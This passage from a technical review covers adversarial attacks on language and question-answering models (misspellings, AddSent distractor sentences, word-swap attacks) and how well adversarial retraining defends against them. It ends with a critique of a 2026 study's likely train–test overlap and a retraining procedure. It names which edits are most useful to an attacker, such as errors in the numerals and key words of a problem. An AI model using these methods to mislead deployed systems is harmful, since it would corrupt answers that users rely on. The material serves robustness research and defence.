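Extended reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 and may have made it more sensitive. But the OpenAI models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, and the 5.7-point gap between the two modes with wrong keys is only about twice its standard error.

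Zhu and colleagues found that adding filler such as "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on the smaller models. The phrases that Mudrakarta and colleagues added to questions in 2018 reduced performance far more, so models may have become better at ignoring empty words. The comparison is loose, because Zhu and colleagues didn't use saliency scores to choose their filler.

A misspelling splits a word into unusual tokens, which attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, an effect Zhu and colleagues call attention diversion. They tried to recover the lost accuracy on mathematics problems by giving four models the attention pattern from the correctly spelled text, the correct token embeddings, or both. Restoring only the attention made three of the models significantly worse, because their attention then went to the right positions but those positions still held the wrong tokens.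 Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

The most useful result for an attacker is that the loss of accuracy depended on which words contained the errors. Swapping letters in the parts of a mathematics problem needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for irrelevant sentences of the same length. The share of attention on the damaged tokens did not predict which answers would change, which is another reason not to choose words by raw attention.

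Errors in numerals did the most harm, making originally correct answers wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when no numeral was changed. But changing 14 to 41 changes the problem, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text. Such cases aren't valid adversarial examples, so the accuracy figures for mathematics make the models look more fragile than they are.

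### How far the results reach to stronger models

These studies used guided attacks only on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. They tested GPT-5.4 only with random errors, and stronger models have come out since.

Larger models seem to handle noise better. Swapping letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics problems by 28 points, and the newer Llama-3.3-70B's by only 13. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, used much heavier noise, inserting an invisible character after every visible one. On the same kind of problem, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. Within each model family, larger models were consistently more robust. A capable model can recover the whole question after this kind of noise, because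 every original character is still there, but it can't recover a number that a typing error has changed.

These trends are weak evidence of how stronger models would handle guided attacks, because random noise doesn't adapt to a model, while a guided attack searches for the few words that most affect the target model's output. The success rates for GPT-4o are therefore a poor basis for estimating how a current model would do under the same attack.

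## Retraining question-answering systems on the attacks

The natural way to fix a fault exposed by an attack is adversarial training, which means training the model on examples like those that fooled it, together with ordinary ones. This usually raises a question-answering system's scores a lot on the attack that supplied the examples, but much less on other attacks. A developer therefore has to find out whether the training has improved the model's reading comprehension or only its ability to recognise one attack.

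### The training loop and its combined loss

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training examples, and adversarial training adds a second term. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, write the total as

L_total = L(Ω) + λ × L(Ω′),

where Ω is the ordinary training data, Ω′ the altered examples, and λ the weight of the altered examples.

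Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on an ordinary question and 0.30 on an altered one. The usual loss, −ln p, is then 0.105 for the ordinary question and 1.204 for the altered one. If the altered question's loss has a weight of λ = 1, it makes up 92% of the total, so training concentrates on it. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces its share to 53%. A high weight corrects errors on altered questions faster but can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

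Every altered example also needs a correct answer. If the edit preserves the meaning, the original answer still applies. Otherwise the developer has to supply a new one, which may be "no answer". Invalid examples can do more damage in retraining than in a test, because the model learns wrong answers from them.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes a training loop called A2T, short for Attacking to Training:

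1. Train the model on ordinary examples for one epoch, which is a full pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack the current model until there are enough successful adversarial examples. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one epoch on the ordinary and adversarial examples together, giving the two losses equal weight.
4. Return to step 2 and attack the updated model. A2T uses three of these adversarial epochs.

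Repeating the attack matters because examples that fooled the model in one round may no longer fool it in the next. In image recognition, developers often generate new examples for every small batch of training data. Text attacks are too slow for this, and many need a second neural network to check similarity, which leaves less memory for the model. A2T therefore generates new examples only once per epoch.

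### Why gradient ranking matters for the loop

Adversarial training needs a faster attack than testing does because it has to attack many texts in every round. A2T ranks words by gradient norm and replaces them with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Its attack took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Switching TextFooler from deletion-based to gradient-based ranking accounts for three-quarters of that reduction. The rest came with a lighter model for checking sentence similarity.

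The table shows how A2T training changed the success rates of five attacks on BERT. Each cell gives the percentage before and after.

| Attack | IMDB reviews | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
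| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Training on A2T's attacks worked well against A2T itself. On IMDB it also helped against the other four attacks, but on the other datasets most of the gains were small, and changes of one or two points could be chance. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose slightly after the training, even though it takes its replacements from the same kind of embeddings as A2T. A2T changes at most 10% of the words and sets strict similarity thresholds, so the training examples probably included too few of the larger changes that TextFooler makes.

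The IMDB results also show why a developer has to run the attack again after retraining. The retrained model correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model, but new TextFooler attacks on the retrained model still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Some of the improvement came from having more varied training data. Back-translation, which translates each text into German and back, involves no attack, but it lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. Another ordinary augmentation method lowered it to 29.5%. On SNLI these methods had little effect, so most of the improvement there came from the adversarial examples.

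A variant of A2T took its replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of from the embeddings. It reduced ordinary accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9%, while standard A2T left it almost unchanged at 90.2%. The researchers suspect that many of BERT's suggestions changed the meaning, which would mean the model trained on wrong labels.

The experiments covered sentiment classification and sentence pairs but not question answering. They also didn't include a version of the loop that chose words in random order, so they show that gradient ranking makes the loop much faster, but not that it produces better training examples.

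Training on word swaps may also be the wrong approach for question answering, where the best-known attack inserts a whole sentence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested whether robustness carries over between these two kinds of attack. The models it studied included rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. The table shows how many steps a HotFlip attack needed on average, counting each failed attack as 512 steps, and how often an irrelevant sentence raised the score of a relevant passage.

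| Training of the reranker | Steps needed by HotFlip | Inserted sentences that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 21.1% |
| HotFlip swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% |
| Several kinds combined | 151 | 0.3% |

Training rerankers on either gradient-guided swaps or inserted text gave no protection against the other attack, but training on both protected against both. Rerankers don't extract answers, so this is only indirect evidence about question answering, but it is a good reason not to train on only one kind of attack.

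### Retraining on AddSent teaches the pattern of the attack

Jia and Liang were the first to retrain a question-answering system on AddSent, their attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. Paying crowd workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the uncorrected sentences. They then trained one BiDAF model on the original data and another on the original data plus the attacked copies.

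They also built a variant called AddSentMod to test what the second model had learned. It puts the misleading sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Original training data | With AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
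| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining more than doubled F1 on AddSent but added only five points on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Doing either lowers the training loss, even if the model understands the question no better than before.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to make these shortcuts useless. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the misleading sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, such as cities. Attacked examples made up 20% of the training data. They used a stronger version of BiDAF and tested it on several variants of AddSent, again measuring F1.

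| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Sentence at the end | At the front | Random position | At the front, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSentDiverse did slightly worse on the original attack but about equally well on all the variants. The position of the added sentences in training mattered most. When Wang and Bansal always put them at the front, F1 was 79.81 on tests with the sentence at the front and 60.22 on tests with it at the end. When they always put them at the end, F1 was 51.96 on the front tests and 79.54 on the end tests. Varying the fake answers had a smaller effect. A model trained with a fixed set of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the test used new ones, compared with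 0.4 for a model trained with varied ones.

Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word in the question and passage, indicating whether a synonym or an antonym of it appears in the other text. With ordinary training, these inputs added only 2.2 points on AddSent. With AddSentDiverse training, they raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91 on AddSent and from 83.49 to 84.49 on ordinary SQuAD. Wang and Bansal suggest that ordinary SQuAD contains too few misleading sentences for a model to learn to use these inputs.

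Their tests don't establish how general the improvement is. All four attacked test sets use AddSent's method of turning a question into a misleading sentence, so a model could learn to recognise sentences of that form. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) notes that a few adversarial training examples can greatly improve scores, and takes this as a sign that such data can reduce a model's biases. But we would also expect a rapid gain if the model had found a simple cue for recognising the attack.

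Training on a mix of attacks helps more against some of them than others. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) gave RoBERTa one attacked copy of every training question, choosing the attack at random. F1 rose from 45.31 to 79.44 on SQuAD passages with distracting sentences. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, it rose only from 36.76 to 44.99 when the attack altered the question. The training mix included both kinds of attack. F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell by 2.34 points.

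### Training on questions whose meaning has changed

Welbl and colleagues changed the question but not the passage. They studied overstability, which they call undersensitivity. According to the passage in one example, the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". BERT gave this answer with a probability of 0.98 when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

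Their main attack replaces names in the question with others of the same type, using beam search to find a version x′ of the original question x for which

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the model's original answer. This condition is stricter than requiring the answer to stay the same, because the model must also become more confident in it. The search needs only the model's probabilities and doesn't use saliency scores. When Welbl and colleagues examined 100 successful attacks, 84 had produced a well-formed question that needed a different answer or had none.

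They then retrained BERT in two ways, with "no answer" as the correct response to every altered question. One version used random name changes, and the other used changes found by the attack. The table gives results for SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The first two columns of figures show the attack's success rate in per cent, with replacement names from the collection used in training and with new names. The other columns show F1 scores on ordinary questions.

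| Training | Attack, same names | Attack, new names | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random changes | 18.9 | 20.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Changes found by the attack | 28.3 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Training on random changes protected the model better than training on changes found by searching. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the model trained on the latter may have overfitted to the attack. The most damaging examples are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train on.

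Retraining with random changes lowered F1 by almost five points on answerable questions and raised it by about the same amount on unanswerable ones, so the drop doesn't show in the overall F1. The model evidently became more likely to reply "no answer", which may account for part of its resistance to the attack. Retraining with the changes found by searching lowered F1 on answerable questions much less, so the choice between the two methods depends on which errors matter more.

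Welbl and colleagues also tested whether the training helped when the test data differed from the training data. They trained a smaller BERT on passages with only one answer candidate of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. A model can answer that question by finding the number and ignoring everything else. The test passages contained several candidates. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column comes from a control in which the training and test data were alike.

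| Type of answer | Ordinary training | With random name changes | No mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The largest gain, 10.9 points for numbers, recovers about a third of the points lost to the mismatch. It is better evidence of careful reading than a high score on the original attack, because the test questions were ordinary. But it came from random changes, so it isn't evidence for guided attacks.

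### Resisting AddSent without training on it

Welbl and colleagues also trained BERT on random name changes and then tested it on AddSent. F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3, although the model had not trained on any AddSent sentences.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, got a similar gain by shifting the embeddings during training. The standard form of this method solves

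min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(e + δ), y) ],

where e stands for the embeddings of the input, y for the correct answer and θ for the model's weights. The inner step uses the gradient to find a small shift δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss as much as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the shifted point. The shifted vectors don't correspond to real words, but this doesn't matter in training because nobody has to read them.

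The standard method shifts each occurrence of a word separately. Yang and colleagues instead used one shift for all occurrences of a word in the passage and another for its occurrences in the question. On AddSent, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 59.7 to 63.2 with the standard method and to 64.7 with theirs. On ordinary SQuAD, F1 rose from 91.5 to 92.1 with the standard method and to 92.3 with theirs.

These gains of four to five points are much smaller than the 9 to 37 points that researchers obtained by training directly on AddSent or its variants. The models and test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, about five points is probably a more realistic estimate of how much retraining helps against an attack the model hasn't trained on.

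Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, generate new adversarial examples from the model's current parameters in every round of training. They report improvements for QANet, BERT and ERNIE 2.0 on five adversarial datasets built in different ways, without a loss on ordinary SQuAD. Improvement on several kinds of attack makes it less likely that the models merely memorised one pattern.

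### Training a filter to drop the added sentence

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a model to remove the misleading text before answering. An extractor reads the passage and question and selects which passage tokens to keep. A predictor then answers from those tokens and the full question. The kept tokens are called a rationale because they are meant to contain the evidence for the answer.

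They trained both parts with a joint loss,

L = CE(ŷ, y) + λ₁ × CE(r̂, r) + λ₂ × ‖r̂‖,

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second compares the extractor's choices r̂ with the correct ones r, which mark every token of the added sentence for removal. The third penalises keeping too much text. To supply r, the developer must know exactly where each training attack is, which is easy when a program inserts it.

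The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD. People corrected the program's sentences in the attacked test set but not those used for training.

| Training | BERT, ordinary | BERT, attacked | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 | 62.8 | 93.2 | 81.0 |
| One attacked copy per example | 86.0 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 90.4 |
| Ten attacked copies per example | 82.2 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
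| One attacked copy, with the filter | 86.5 | 83.1 | 93.3 | 91.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the attacked examples themselves. The filter added 2.7 points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa, while roughly doubling the number of parameters. Because Zhang and colleagues trained each system only once, the gain for RoBERTa could be due to chance. Using ten attacked copies instead of one made both models worse.

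The filter still kept 27.8% of the attack tokens in the BERT system and 16.1% in the RoBERTa system, along with about 99% of the original text. It kept 6% or less of the attack tokens on two other datasets, but a program had written both the training and the test sentences for those. The difference suggests that the filter had partly learned what the program's raw output looks like.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether human explanations could replace the attack labels. On those two datasets, people had marked the passages that support each answer. Extractors trained only on these marks, without any attacked examples, kept 60% to 92% of the attack tokens. This is probably because people mark text closely related to the question, so a model can learn to pick out any text that seems related, including AddSent's sentences, which are designed to look that way.

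The filter uses an explanation to defend the model, not to build attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested it only against AddSent and note that it would need substantial changes to handle attacks that delete or replace words.

### The 2026 ELECTRA study and its test data

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report some of the highest AddSent scores after retraining. They fine-tuned two sizes of ELECTRA, a BERT-like model, on mixtures of ordinary SQuAD and AddSent examples. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

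| Model | Share of AddSent in training | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 14 million parameters | None | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| Small | 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| Small | 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| Small | 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| Small | 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |
| Base, 110 million parameters | None | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| Base | 20% | 88.43 | 89.97 |

The small model became more robust but much less accurate on ordinary questions, and it got worse on both tests with 30% or more AddSent examples. The base model improved on both. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacks the capacity to learn both kinds of example and that a larger model removes the tradeoff.

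That conclusion depends on the test questions being new to the model, which there are several reasons to doubt. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers split AddSent into training and test examples. One of its tables classifies 3,560 AddSent items, and the training set had 1,779, almost exactly half. The retrained models' scores fit a test set of 1,780 items (88.43%, for example, is 1,574 out of 1,780). The two sets were therefore probably halves of the same file.

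Two halves of this file can share questions even if they share no items. Jia and Liang built AddSent from 1,000 SQuAD questions, with several versions of many of them, so 3,560 items would mean an average of between three and four versions per question. If a question has four versions and each goes into a half at random, a version in the test half has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one of the other three in the training half. The model could then answer many test items by remembering the question. Splitting the file by question would have prevented this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

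Memorisation cannot explain most of the 4.5-point rise in ordinary accuracy. AddSent's questions come from SQuAD's development set, which is also the ordinary test here, but the 1,000 questions are less than a tenth of that set. Even if the model had memorised all of them, its ordinary accuracy would have risen by only about 1.4 points.

The overlap between training and test questions may be larger. The paper reports 10,570 ordinary training examples, which is exactly the size of the SQuAD 1.1 development set. If the researchers took the examples from that set, the model had already seen the questions in both tests. The figure may be a reporting error, since the paper also gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture. The small model's 15-point drop on ordinary SQuAD is also evidence against a larger overlap, because training on the test questions should have helped it too.

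The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the training and test data overlapped, so the 88.43% shouldn't be taken as a measure of robustness to new questions. A replication should separate the data by article and include an attack other than AddSent, which the study didn't do.

The same caution applies to smaller differences in the study. Adding a loss that rewards the model for ranking the correct answer above other names of the same type raised the AddSent score from 88.43% to 89.89%. This is a gain of 26 items out of 1,780, and chance could explain much of it.

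*Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers a better way to separate training data from test data. It introduces NoisyInstruct, a dataset for training language models to find correct answers among distracting material. The researchers took all of its content from sources not used in their benchmark and checked that no examples overlapped or were very similar.

### Which studies used saliency to build the training attacks

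| Study | Task | How it chose the training edits | Ranked words by saliency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Classification, sentence pairs | Gradient ranking, then synonyms | Yes |
| Jia and Liang | Question answering | Fixed rules | No |
| Wang and Bansal | Question answering | Fixed rules, random position and fake answer | No |
| Welbl and colleagues | Question answering | Random changes, or a search using the model's probabilities | No |
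| Yang and colleagues | Question answering | Gradient-based shifts of the embeddings | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Question answering, fact checking | Fixed rules | No |
| Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh | Question answering | Existing AddSent examples | No |

XAI-Attack picks words with LIME, but Bayer and colleagues used it to retrain and test models on classification tasks, as with A2T. Liu and colleagues generate examples with the question-answering model itself, but they use its parameters rather than ranking the input words by importance.

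The closest exception is Feng and colleagues, who trained a model on questions they had shortened by input reduction. They measured success by how many words the model needed afterward, not by how well it resisted attacks.

Little direct evidence therefore supports retraining question-answering systems on saliency-guided attacks. None of these studies trains one question-answering model on guided examples and another on an equal number of random ones, then tests both on a new attack. In the closest comparison, by Welbl and colleagues, random examples gave better protection than examples found by a search that did not use saliency.

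### A procedure for retraining

1. **Separate the data.** Divide the passages into training, development and test sets by article before altering anything. All versions of a question then stay in the same set. Reserve at least one kind of attack for the final test.
2. **Attack.** Run a guided attack and a random-order control on the development questions. Have people check the successful examples, and record the model's ordinary accuracy.
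3. **Diagnose.** Use the saliency scores to form a specific hypothesis and test it on many questions. In the museum example, the low score for "open" suggests that the model ignores the verb, and changing the verb tests this.
4. **Add data.** Build new examples from the training articles, covering different verbs, subjects and sentence positions. Include edits that should change the answer, edits that shouldn't, and questions with no answer. An adversarial share of 20% is a reasonable start, since it worked for Wang and Bansal. Prepare an equally large set with randomly chosen edits.
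5. **Retrain.** Train several copies of the model on each of three datasets: the original data, the original data with guided examples, and the original data with random examples.
6. **Retest.** Attack every retrained model from scratch, then run the reserved attack. Report ordinary accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that often replies "no answer" can look robust.

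If training on the guided examples makes the model more robust to the reserved attack than training on the random ones, the saliency scores helped to choose better training data. If both sets work equally well, the developer can skip computing the scores. If the model improves only on the attack used in training, it has probably learned that attack's pattern, and the developer should vary the examples more and retrain. The results on the reserved attack will then have influenced the training, so the next final test needs a new attack.
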